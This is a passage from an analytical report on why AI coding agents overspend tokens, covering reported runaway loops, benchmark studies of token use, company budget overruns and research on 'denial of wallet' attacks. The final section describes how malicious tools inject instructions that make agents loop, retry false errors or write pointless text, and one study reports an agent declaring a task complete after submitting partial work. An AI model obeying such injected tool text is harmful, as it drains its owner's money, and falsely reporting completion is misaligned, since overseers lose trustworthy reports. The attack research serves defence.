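Khan selected projects partly because they had reports of overspending, then searched them for more. This method can show that a failure recurs in independently developed software but, like the disk reports, can't show how often it occurs. Khan acknowledges this limit and makes no claim about frequency.

The same problem affects Khan's finding that no overrun in the catalogue "was prevented before any user paid for it", which follows largely from how Khan collected the cases. When a spending cap stops a runaway loop after 50 cents, the user has little reason to open an issue about overspending. Even if caps stopped 99% of runaway loops, a catalogue of reported overruns would consist almost entirely of the other 1%.

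Khan also observes that fixes arrive quickly, and gives four examples of bugs fixed within two days. But the catalogue has twice as many unfixed bugs as fixed ones, including a smolagents issue that had been open for more than 13 months.

The catalogue has 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024, 52 from 2025, and 15 from the first four months of 2026. These counts don't establish a trend in risk. Agent software spread rapidly over the same period, so the number of reports could have risen even if each user's risk had fallen.

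### The comparison sample

To check whether the choice of projects had created the pattern, Khan assembled a second sample of 20 projects without requiring any sign of cost problems. These were the most-starred results for the search "LLM agent", with some exclusions. Khan downloaded 3,461 issues and read 186 in full. Of these, 63 issues from 12 projects appeared to qualify (the match with the 63 confirmed incidents is a coincidence).

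This is decent evidence that the failures also occur outside the original 21 projects. The four main mechanism groups appeared again, along with a new one, in which rate limits increased token use. The figure of 12 in 20 is not the share of projects where users overspent, because qualifying reports included feature requests, such as three for a budget manager in SuperAGI. A popular project with thousands of issues is also likely to have at least one about cost, even if very few users are affected.

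The coding was weaker than in the main catalogue. One person did all of it, and Khan had full threads for only about 25 of the 63 reports. For the rest, Khan had only the title and first comment. Khan found that the original search terms would have caught 61 of the 63, but this figure leaves out any relevant reports that the screening missed.

### Later first-hand reports

Nobody seems to have published a later collection on this scale, but individual users have described similar failures in coding agents, including some that are not in Khan's catalogue.

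Several cases again involve compaction. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user reports asking for a relatively small change to a project. Codex announced its planned changes, compacted its context, then announced the same changes again, repeating this overnight until it had used up the user's entire weekly allowance. Another user's report, *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, describes Codex rereading the same files after each compaction without making an edit. A reply mentions 993 open Codex issues matching the word "compact", though these may not all describe loops.

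Most sessions never compact their context, so they cannot enter a compaction loop. SyFI TraceLab, a collection of recorded coding-agent sessions from the University of Washington, contains 5,319 Claude Code sessions, of which 235 (4.4%) had any compaction. Of those, 99% had 12 compactions or fewer, so perhaps two or three sessions had more. Compaction was more common in Codex, where 477 of 2,739 sessions (17.4%) had at least one, and about five had more than 37. Long, productive runs can also compact that often, so even these few sessions may not have been loops. TraceLab is not a sample of all users, but it includes a total number of sessions, which Khan's catalogue lacks, and it suggests that long compaction loops are rare.

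Other loops repeat the same request or file read. In *Infinity request loop*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports that it kept resending requests and processing the same files until the credits ran out. A Cursor user describes an agent that read one range of lines dozens or hundreds of times (*Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*). *WARNING*, another thread on Cursor's forum, reports a spike of 96 million tokens in early 2026, with high cache reads and no new code. The spike probably cost less than its size suggests, since 96 million tokens come to about $19 at the Opus 5.5 price for cached reads, compared with $384 at the uncached price.

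A session can also become expensive without a loop. Anthropic found a defect in how Claude Code dropped parts of the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. This changed the text at the start of each request, so the cache no longer matched. Anthropic believes the defect explains reports of usage limits running out faster than expected. The users may have been working exactly as before while each step used more of their allowance.

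The best-documented large bill appears in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, because the user checked it against a billing export. The user was running ten Codex sessions to analyse images and videos. After one session used up its subscription allowance, the work continued through a pay-as-you-go account. On July 19, it made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost roughly $453. The month's bill was $812.47, although the user had set a $600 limit. The average request was only about 32,000 tokens, so the cost came mainly from the number of requests rather than from a very long context.

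*One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* reports that a developer scheduled Claude to check for code changes every 30 minutes, and that it ran 46 times over 26 hours. This viral story has partial first-hand support from the Reddit user u/procrastinator_eng, who appears to be the developer. The user blames the expired cache, which meant that every check was billed for storing the whole context again, as in the earlier overnight example. This alone can't easily account for $6,000. Even with a million-token context, storing it 46 times would cost about $230 at Opus 5.5 prices, and a somewhat higher price for the older model would not make up the difference. Either each run made many expensive requests, or most of the money went on a second session that the developer had also left open.

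According to a widely circulated story, four LangChain agents spent an even larger sum, $47,000, in an 11-day loop. Kelly retells it on the website of Waxell, a software vendor, but no first-hand account or bill has surfaced, so it should not count as an incident.

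## Measurements of token use in coding tasks

Bug reports reveal little about ordinary runs. Several research groups have instead given agents fixed tasks and recorded what each run used. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that check the agent's fix. Each model attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs, all using the open-source agent program OpenHands.

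Bai and colleagues added up the input and output tokens in the usage records of each model call, so context counts again each time it is re-sent.

### The figure of 1,000 times more tokens

According to the paper's abstract, agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than "code reasoning and code chat". In the detailed results, they use 1,200 times more than a multi-turn conversation about a coding problem and 3,500 times more than a single reasoning question answered without tools.

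These ratios compare different jobs, so they don't show that an agent wastes 99.9% of its tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, put the average SWE-bench Verified task at about 4 million tokens, which implies only about 3,300 for a typical chat. That would leave little room for reading a repository. Much of the 4 million is also the same text sent again. (Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but re-sending makes it roughly quadratic, as explained earlier.)

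Input makes up nearly all of the tokens, but its share of the bill varies. Bai and colleagues split each Claude Sonnet 4.5 run into five phases, from setup to final checks, and found that cached reads were the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 in which output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Trimming the context would therefore have saved Smékal a much smaller share of the bill.

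The dollar figures for the GPT-5 models in Bai and colleagues' study may be somewhat too high, because a formula in the appendix sets the price of cached input at 20% of the normal input price, while the prices listed beside it imply 10%. This doesn't affect the token counts.

### How much runs of the same task differ

When a model ran the same task four times, its largest run used on average about twice as many tokens as its smallest. The paper's often-quoted factor of 30 between two runs of one task is the extreme. Trivedi and Schmitt ran Claude Code ten times on each version of their tasks and found a typical factor of about 2.5. On their most variable task, ten runs of the same version used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens.

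Smékal repeated each setting 15 times and reports a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34. About two-thirds of runs therefore fall between the median divided by 1.34 and the median multiplied by 1.34. For a task with a median of 4 million tokens, that range is 3.0 to 5.4 million.

The three studies agree surprisingly well. If token use is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm forms a bell curve, and has Smékal's spread, the largest of four runs should use about 1.8 times as many tokens as the smallest. For ten runs, the ratio should be about 2.5. About 9% of runs should fall more than 50% from the median, and Trivedi and Schmitt dropped 9.7% of theirs for doing so. Dropping them made sense for comparing clean and messy code, but the dropped runs with high token use are the ones a quota would affect.

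### Do expensive runs get better results?

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

Token use also differed widely between models. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and Kimi K2 had the highest use and the lowest success rate. The models ranked similarly by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the gap doesn't come from some models making progress on harder problems. The gap was wider on the 100 tasks that no model solved. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on these than on the tasks that all eight solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

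Stopping expensive runs can leave solvable tasks unsolved, because a run may be expensive when the agent hits a difficulty and needs extra steps to get past it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a Google-led study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks under different caps on tool calls. Raising the cap from 50 calls to 70 increased the share of solved tasks from 36.8% to 63.0%, while the average token cost rose only from 18.5 to 21.6 cents.

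### What a cap at twice the median would stop

Suppose a team knows from repeated runs that one kind of task uses a median of 4 million tokens, and sets a hard limit of 8 million. If token use is lognormal with Smékal's spread (a geometric standard deviation of 1.34), the limit is ln 2 / ln 1.34 = 2.37 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale. About 0.9% of runs, or one in 110, would exceed it.

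A cap of around 8 million tokens would stop one run in 110. Most of those would be sound runs that needed more tokens than usual, since 97% of the runs in Smékal's main analysis solved their task. Losing them seems acceptable if the cap also stops a runaway loop.

But teams often set one cap for many different tasks. In an invented example, the median across all runs is still 4 million tokens, but two-thirds of the tasks have their own medians between 2 and 8 million. The same 8-million cap now stops 18% of runs. The table shows how this share changes with the cap. Its middle column uses a spread of about 1.9, a rough estimate from the ten runs between 1.4 and 10.6 million tokens.

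| Cap | One typical task | One highly variable task | Many tasks sharing a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × median | 8% | 27% | 29% |
| 2 × median | 0.9% | 15% | 18% |
| 3 × median | under 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

The shared cap of 8 million tokens mostly stops large tasks. A task that uses a median of 12 million tokens would hit the cap in about 92% of its runs, so an automatic retry would usually waste another 8 million. A separate cap for each task would avoid most of this, but someone has to estimate how many tokens each task needs.

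### Predicting what a task will use

Human judgements of a task's difficulty help only a little in predicting its token use. SWE-bench Verified includes developers' estimates of how long each fix would take a person. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

Each model also predicted its own token use. The agent could inspect the repository and run existing tests, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even the best estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared). For input tokens, the highest correlation was 0.38, from Kimi K2.

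All eight models tended to underestimate their token use, especially for input. The underestimates don't appear to come from the prompt's worked example, which gave an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, well below the 4-million average. When Bai and colleagues removed the example and retested two models, the underestimates got worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, predicting a task's cost was more than twice as expensive as doing the task, while for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much as the task.

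Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, quotes Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, as concluding that agents "are not capable of predicting their own token costs". This is a bit too strong, because a weak correlation can still help flag tasks that are likely to be expensive, though it is much too weak for setting a tight cap.

Smékal used a single trial run costing 11 cents to predict what the same task would cost with other descriptions and thinking settings, which cut the typical error from 161% to 36%. Covering the true cost in 90% of cases still required a budget of 1.9 times the prediction. The study had only five tasks, and a trial run is less useful for budgeting a one-off job because it may well complete the job itself.

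Forecasts of token use improve once a run is under way. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on recorded runs to predict the remaining token use. Its forecasts before a run started were on average slightly worse than those of the best existing method, but its forecasts made after each completed call had 28% lower error than the best competitor's. The agents' own models also gave ranges before starting that should have contained the true total 90% of the time. They contained it only 52.7% of the time, compared with 82% for TokenCast's ranges.

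In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs and asked five models at each step how much more budget they would need, or whether success had become impossible. The models were also too optimistic here. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping each run when the model first answered "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That tradeoff is worthwhile, but nobody has shown that a model in a runaway loop would report that success was impossible.

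### Telling an agent its remaining budget

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents use a limited budget better when they can see it. Their Budget Tracker adds a short message after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. It also includes guidance at the start on how to behave when the budget is high or low.

With a cap of 50 tool calls, the tracker increased the share of coding tasks solved from 36.8% to 55.4%, while the average cost rose from 18.50 to 18.88 cents. With a cap of 70, the share rose from 63% to 70% and the cost rose by 8%.

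Liu and colleagues report a 31% saving for web searches, but this compares an agent with the tracker and a cap of 10 calls per tool to one with no tracker and a cap of 100. When both had a cap of 10, the agent with the tracker cost more (6.8 cents per question instead of 5.2) and answered more questions correctly. The saving therefore came from the lower cap, and the tracker offset the resulting loss of accuracy.

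The coding result is probably due to the agent finishing in time. The researchers used mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program that requires the model to submit its work explicitly. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes adding a count of used commands to the same program, because agents otherwise tended to use up the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

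*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, which found no benefit from telling a model its token budget. A small open model was given short programs to repair, with 544 runs in each condition. Some prompts stated the budget, and others included a neutral sentence of similar length as a placebo. Under the same enforced cap, the model solved 57.9% of tasks with the budget sentence and 60.7% with the neutral one, and used almost the same number of tokens in both conditions. A running countdown did not help either. With no added sentence, the model solved 53.5%, so adding any sentence seemed to help.

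Liu and colleagues had no such placebo, so part of their gain may come from the extra text. The extra text probably doesn't explain all of it, since their gain at 50 calls was 18.6 points and the neutral sentence added only 7.2. The tasks also differed, because Nabi and colleagues' program tested a complete solution after every turn, so the model could not lose finished work by forgetting to submit it. Nabi and colleagues also set their budget in tokens, which a model cannot easily count, while an agent can keep track of tool calls.

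Nabi and colleagues also tested an unenforced budget of 1,532 tokens, stated only in the prompt. In 121 of the 544 runs, the model continued until it reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, about 26 times the stated budget. Without the budget sentence, 136 runs reached the ceiling, so the sentence may have made a small difference, but it clearly did not work as a limit.

Larger models can misjudge a stated budget, either running out of tokens or stopping too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens per run, and many used them all before finishing. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

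### What short benchmark tasks leave out

Most of these measurements concern tasks that a developer could finish in an afternoon. Only three of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are rated as taking more than four hours. Bai and colleagues' agent carried its full history forward unchanged, so their data do not cover the effect of repeated compaction on token use. The benchmarks also do not include scheduled checks in a session left open overnight.

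Benchmarks also cut runaway loops short. Lin and colleagues stopped SWE-bench runs after 160 turns, and Nabi and colleagues allowed only ten. In such data, a loop that would have continued all weekend appears as a failed run with moderate token use.

Total token use could be more or less predictable in a long run than in a short one. If a run consisted of ten independent tasks of similar size, each with Smékal's spread, high and low results would partly cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only about 10%. But the steps of a real session depend on each other. An early mistake can create days of extra work, and a long context makes every later step use more tokens. The 25-hour Codex run described earlier used about 13 million tokens, roughly three times the SWE-bench average, but a single run can't show how much usage varies. The two figures also may not count cached tokens in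 the same way.

### No measurement of disk space per run

No published study seems to have measured how much disk space a coding agent uses during a run or leaves occupied afterward. The closest work measures disk traffic. *AgBench* (2026) records how many bytes each container reads and writes, and *PeakBench* (2026) measures disk activity for individual tool calls. *AgentCgroup* (2026) examines the load that coding agents put on the operating system over 144 tasks, but its main test concerns competition for memory.

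Disk traffic is a poor measure of how much disk space an agent uses, as the Codex logging bug showed. A useful measurement would compare free space before and after each run, including caches and temporary folders outside the project. Even with this check, existing benchmark set-ups could miss much of the growth. For example, Trivedi and Schmitt's containers already held the build tools and caches that each project needed, whereas an agent in a new worktree often has to create them itself.

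## Company accounts and surveys of overspending

Companies mostly report totals, such as a monthly bill or an amount over budget, whereas benchmarks measure single tasks. A total can grow because agents are stuck in loops, more people use agents than the company planned for, or somebody deliberately starts a very large job. Headlines often describe all three cases as out-of-control AI spending.

### Uber's 2026 budget

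Uber is the best-known case. Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026) reports that the company gave its engineers Claude Code and Cursor in December 2025, and that the share of developers using coding agents rose from 32% in February to 84% in March. In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told the news site The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already".

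The overspending is therefore well established, but accounts differ on which budget Uber exhausted. The Information calls it Uber's AI budget for the full year, Quartz (2026) its Claude Code budget, and Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) its IT budget. The last is probably a slip, since a company's IT budget normally covers far more than AI. None of these reports gives an amount, so the budget may have been too small. Willison finds the overrun unsurprising because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber had also encouraged heavy use with leaderboards that ranked engineers by how much they used AI.

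Uber then introduced a spending limit, often reported as $1,500 per employee per month. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), the limit applied to each coding tool separately, so an engineer with both Claude Code and Cursor could spend $3,000. By August, Uber instead had one shared allowance across all interactive tools, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending and a manager's approval required for more, according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* by Uber engineer Medisetty (2026). Medisetty says the aim was to avoid strict caps.

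Weekly agent requests at Uber grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. Stable spending could still put Uber well over its original budget. If the year's budget lasted four months and monthly spending then stayed at or above the average for those months, Uber would spend at least three times its budget in 2026.

Medisetty attributes the stable spending to many small changes. Uber's programs now compact the context at 400,000 tokens, use cheaper models for subagents by default, and keep the cache for an hour in interactive sessions. Uber also stopped loading every tool's description into every session, which had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to each request when more than 100 tools were installed. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by 34% from its peak. That would offset only about a 50% increase in requests,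 so moving work to cheaper models probably made a large difference too.

Most of these changes reduce waste in sessions that are otherwise working normally. In one of Medisetty's tests, a database query returned 50 rows from a very wide table. The query used 1.4 million tokens when the model handled the result directly, and 900 when a script ran the query and returned a summary.

### The reported $500 million month

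*AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (Axios, 2026) reports a much larger figure. An unnamed consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on employees' Claude licences. Later stories repeat this claim without a second source.

In June, Fortune (2026) still described the company only as the consultant's client. In August, the magazine named Amazon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, writes that Amazon "reportedly" spent the money, but cites no report. There is no good reason to accept that the client was Amazon.

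The $500 million figure is hard to believe but not impossible. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was then running at nearly $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. One client would have supplied about 12% of a typical month's revenue. Spending that much would take 333,000 employees at $1,500 each, or 50,000 at $10,000 each, so only a very large company could do it through staff licences.

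According to a summary of Anthropic's stock-market filing by the research firm Sacra, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026. A customer could spend $500 million in one month and stay well below that share, so the filing doesn't settle whether one did.

The evidence for smaller overruns at Amazon is better. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* relays a Financial Times report on internal documents. The largest overrun came from a system meant to match author details with product listings. It went 860% over budget, and Amazon took about five months to notice. Despite the headline, the system sounds more like bulk data processing than a coding agent. Amazon called the cases "small, isolated examples".

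### A small company spending $10,000 a week

*How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (Pike, 2026) describes how Pike and a co-founder, Jenn, automated more and more of their start-up's programming. By April, agents were fixing merge conflicts, updating outdated dependencies and doing other maintenance, and Jenn was shipping up to 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. The providers repeatedly emailed about charges beyond the plans' allowances. When Pike eventually added up the spending, it came to about $10,000 a week.

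One cause was the interaction between two automations. The founders had set up automatic checks, some of which used a language model, to run on every push to GitHub. They had also moved much of the work to Cursor's cloud agents, which have standing instructions to keep going and to push unfinished work often. These agents pushed about ten times as often as sessions directed by a person. If each push starts the same paid checks, checking costs about ten times as much, even if the finished code is the same. Agents were also running tests in a mode that printed every detail, when they needed only the word "success".

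Pike and Jenn cut the spending sharply within a couple of days and kept most of their speed, though Pike doesn't give the new figure. That suggests much of the $10,000 was avoidable. But the agents weren't stuck, and many of the changes they made were useful. At 30 pull requests every working day, each would have cost about $67, which may be reasonable for a new feature but is expensive for a routine update.

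The warning emails were a soft limit, and they failed even though the founders saw them. Pike had come to see extra charges as normal for a fast-growing start-up.

### Fifteen companies and a regional survey

In April 2026, Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, asked developers at 15 businesses about token spending. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, prints 14 anonymous accounts, from a company with a handful of developers to corporations with more than 10,000 employees. Most describe growing use or expensive default settings:

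- At a start-up with seven developers, monthly spending per developer rose from about $200 to $3,000 in six months.
- At a finance company with about 2,000 employees, people used up a planned allowance of $100 in three to five working days. Many had chosen the most expensive model without realising how little it added.
- A director at a large technology company blamed a high-effort setting that people used even for trivial tasks.
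- At a healthcare company, one engineer spent $1,400 in a day on a long Claude Code session, and the manager wanted the team to spend more.

Only one of the 14 accounts describes a clear technical fault. Someone at an infrastructure company spent about $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake, which the company caught and corrected. One case is too few to estimate how common such faults are, especially as Orosz asked about rising costs in general. About half the companies had decided to let spending rise and measure the results. A games studio still hadn't introduced Claude Code because $200 per developer per month seemed too expensive.

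The market-research company IDC surveyed organisations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa in April 2026 and found that 61% had exceeded their 2025 budget for cloud AI (*Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn't*, 2026). Of those overruns, 83% were under 15%, so only about 10% of all the organisations (0.61 × 0.17) overspent by 15% or more.

IDC calls the survey global despite its regional coverage, and the article gives no sample size. An overrun seems to mean any spending above the budget, however small. The budget was for 2025, before most of the growth Orosz describes, and covered all AI services bought through the cloud. So the survey is weak evidence about coding agents in 2026. IDC says the small overruns show that early oversight limits overspending, but it doesn't compare companies with and without such oversight.

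Lichtenberg cites a survey by WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That figure is close to IDC's 61% but measures something different, because a company can go over budget on one project and still keep its total spending within plan.

Heavy spending seems to be concentrated in a small number of companies. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, cite data from the payments company Ramp in which the median customer spent $136 a year per employee on AI, while a customer at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues also talked with more than 50 companies, most of which had set a monthly cap of $250 or more per employee. Many employees never came close to their cap. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to investors and is optimistic about AI revenue, but the very uneven spending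 they report is consistent with Orosz's accounts.

### Runaway agents, wider use and deliberate runs

Medisetty breaks spending down into six factors:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn here is one instruction from the user and everything the agent does in response. Wider adoption raises the first factor, a runaway loop mainly raises the number of requests per turn, and a more expensive default model raises the price. Any of these can triple the bill, and a company can't tell from the total alone which one caused the increase.

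A rough calculation shows that one stuck agent can account for a much larger share of a small team's bill than of a large company's. Suppose 100 developers each make 400 requests a day at 5 cents per request, which is close to the cached cost in the earlier examples. They spend $2,000 a day. If the number of developers using agents triples, daily spending rises to $6,000. An agent stuck in a loop that sends a request every ten seconds makes 8,640 requests a day and costs $432, so nine or ten such loops would have to run around the clock to add as much as the new users do. In a team of five developers, who normally spend $100 a day, one loop would more than quintuple the bill.

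Wider use is a more likely explanation for Uber's overrun than runaway loops, especially since the share of developers using agents more than doubled in a month. Runaway loops probably contributed too, but there is no public figure for how much. Uber now tracks how much users, requests and tokens each contribute to a change in cost, but Medisetty doesn't publish that breakdown for the months when the budget ran out.

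Deliberate runs can cost as much as runaway ones. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents worked on shared code without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The model usage cost $20,000, or about $10 per session and 20 cents per line of code.

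Judged by the bill alone, Carlini's project would look much worse than the $6,000 overnight incident described earlier, but he chose to start a large job and got a working compiler from it. A company-wide cap of $5,000 per project would have stopped both.

Some users waste tokens deliberately, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. According to Huang and colleagues, Meta employees competed for places on a leaderboard of token use by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. Such a session could look like a runaway loop in a log, but the agent is doing what its user wants, and the fix is to remove the incentive. Meta's dashboard shut down soon after The Information reported on it.

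Executives' recollections are unreliable evidence of what caused overspending. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive in Lichtenberg's article, spent $1,000 over a weekend because his account automatically bought another $1,000 of tokens whenever it ran out. The headline attributes the spending to his agent, and Jenkins says the agent's own mistakes often waste money. But he was also steering the project from his phone, and he describes asking for "more of that" until the work had gone somewhere he didn't want. Only the session records could show how much of the money was spent on the agent's mistakes and how much on his changes of mind.

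The surveys have a similar problem, because a finance director can answer their questions about exceeded budgets from invoices without knowing what any agent did. IDC found that engineers typically see unusual spending in real time but lack authority over the budget, while finance departments have the authority but may learn of the problem weeks later. The people who answer questions about budgets may therefore not know why the money was spent.

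### Why flat-rate plans have limits

A company that sells model use for a fixed monthly fee bears the cost of heavy use itself. Such a plan works if most subscribers use much less than they could, so that their fees cover the heavy users. Unattended agents upset this balance. A person who works 40 hours a week leaves the subscription idle for the other 128, but an agent can use it for all 168, and several agents can use it at once.

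In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its paid individual plans, on top of its existing five-hour limits. It said some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously, and that one user on a $200-a-month plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model use. Use worth $20,000 would equal the monthly fees of 100 subscribers on that plan, though Anthropic's costs are presumably below its list prices. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

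The current team and enterprise terms described earlier still include weekly limits and the option to pay for more usage. In April 2026, Orosz reported that Anthropic and GitHub Copilot were starting to limit less profitable individual users so they could serve business customers, whose spending had grown at least tenfold within months.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had replaced the flat fee with per-token charges for many business customers. This change may also have caused overruns in early 2026, because it could raise a company's bill even if its engineers changed nothing. The Information found many firms struggling with the change, and Orosz noted that Anthropic stopped subsidising enterprise plans at about the time Uber's budget ran out. The timing suggests that the new pricing may have contributed to Uber's overrun, but Neppalli Naga attributed it to growing use, and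 Uber hasn't said how much the new pricing added.

The change also moved the cost of a runaway loop from Anthropic to its customers, because a loop that once only used up an employee's allowance now adds to the employer's bill.

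## Experiments with attacks that exhaust an agent's resources

Accidents and heavy use can explain the cases so far, but an outsider can also deliberately make an agent waste resources. An attack that makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users, for example by filling its disk, is a denial of service. Security researchers use the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that leaves the service running but drives up its owner's usage bill.

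Agents read web pages, use add-ons written by strangers, and call remote tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Text from these sources enters the context together with the user's request, and the model may follow instructions hidden in it. An attacker who controls one source can therefore prolong the agent's work without the owner's password or account, and the owner pays for every extra step.

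### Three ways to raise the cost

In the simplest attack, a tool gives the right answer but attaches a lot of useless text, which the agent program resends at every later step. If a tool's first reply in a 100-step run contains 10,000 useless tokens, they add 990,000 input tokens. At the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, that costs about $4 without caching and 25 cents with it.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, isolated this effect in a small test. An agent had to find facts in a three-page document through a search tool whose first reply contained 400 extra tokens. Each of the next three requests was 404 to 407 tokens longer than in a normal run, although the later replies contained nothing extra. When every reply contained extra tokens, the requests were longer by 404, then 812, then 1,214 tokens. The agent still completed the task in all eight sessions.

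A second method is to make the agent take needless steps. Instead of its result, the tool returns a request for another call, perhaps to fetch the next page or complete a supposed verification. The tool can also require the model to write a long text for each call, which uses output tokens, and these cost more than input tokens.

The third method is to return false errors. Many faults are temporary, so retrying after a timeout is usually sensible, and an agent that receives a false timeout will probably try again. In principle, it can keep retrying until some limit stops the run.

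In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured a mild version of this on simulated customer-service tasks. Up to four false timeouts per task raised average token use only from 179,400 to 218,300, but reduced the share of tasks completed from 76% to 43%. Because the errors stopped after four at most, the experiment doesn't show how long an agent would have continued in an endless loop. A single oversized tool reply of 512 KiB raised average use much more, to 912,800 tokens.

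### Why a cap on each reply does not limit the run

Programs can usually cap the length of each model reply, but a run of n replies capped at M tokens each can still produce up to n × M tokens in total. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this.

Zhou and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one tool server and can change only the text that the server presents to the agent. The tool keeps its name and function and eventually returns the correct answer, but first it makes the agent call it several times and write a long, pointless text in each call. An automated search refined the wording to make the agent write more without making the task fail. The researchers tested six models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large, in a simulated agent on 464 simple questions that each needed one tool.

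Each reply was capped at 16,384 tokens, but the attacked runs produced 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens on average, depending on the model and question set, or 3.5 to 5.5 times the cap. The program also re-sends earlier replies as input with each request, so by the sixth request, five replies of maximum length would have added 16,384 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 245,760 input tokens. Limiting the whole run requires a cap on its total tokens, or on both the number of steps and the size of each request.

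### Large multiples, small bills

The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* multiplied output by between 65 and 658. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, from an average of 87 tokens to 57,255. At the Opus 5.5 price of $20 per million output tokens, that would raise the output cost per question from about a fifth of a cent to $1.15. The multiple is so high partly because the normal output is very short. It counts only output tokens, not input, although the paper's abstract calls it an increase in "per-query cost".

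Under attack, 76% to 96% of runs both wasted resources as intended and gave a correct answer. Without the attack, the agents answered 84% to 100% of questions correctly. The gap for a given model and question set was 2 to 19 percentage points, so the attack preserved most correct answers. The true loss of accuracy may be smaller, because runs that answered correctly without the long detour were counted as failed attacks and left out of the first figure.

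Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, built 14 malicious tools on three servers that lead agents into loops. Token use rose by up to 142.4 times, and task results sometimes got worse. Settings meant to make the model more concise did not reliably help, perhaps because much of the token use comes from the number of steps.

These multiples shrink in a more realistic setting. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tested a malicious add-on in a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its host machine. The add-on makes the agent go through several rounds of false verification before a helper program releases the correct answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original version of the study, from March 2026, reported six to seven times normal token use, and about nine times in a costly failure. A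 later version tested three models at three strengths of attack:

| Model | Input tokens compared with a normal request | Cost of a normal request | Cost under the strongest attack | Expected answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 to 16.4 times | $0.02 | $0.29 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.7 to 2.9 times | $0.008 | $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 to 5.1 times | $0.19 | $1.01 | Not under the strongest attack |

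The multiples seem to be smaller mainly because these agents could run code. They often wrote a short script to generate the required text instead of writing it out. No model's output exceeded about 5,300 tokens, compared with tens of thousands in the simulator. When Dong and colleagues changed one required value in each round so that the agent could not reuse its earlier text, DeepSeek updated its script. The extra rounds still added to the agents' token use.

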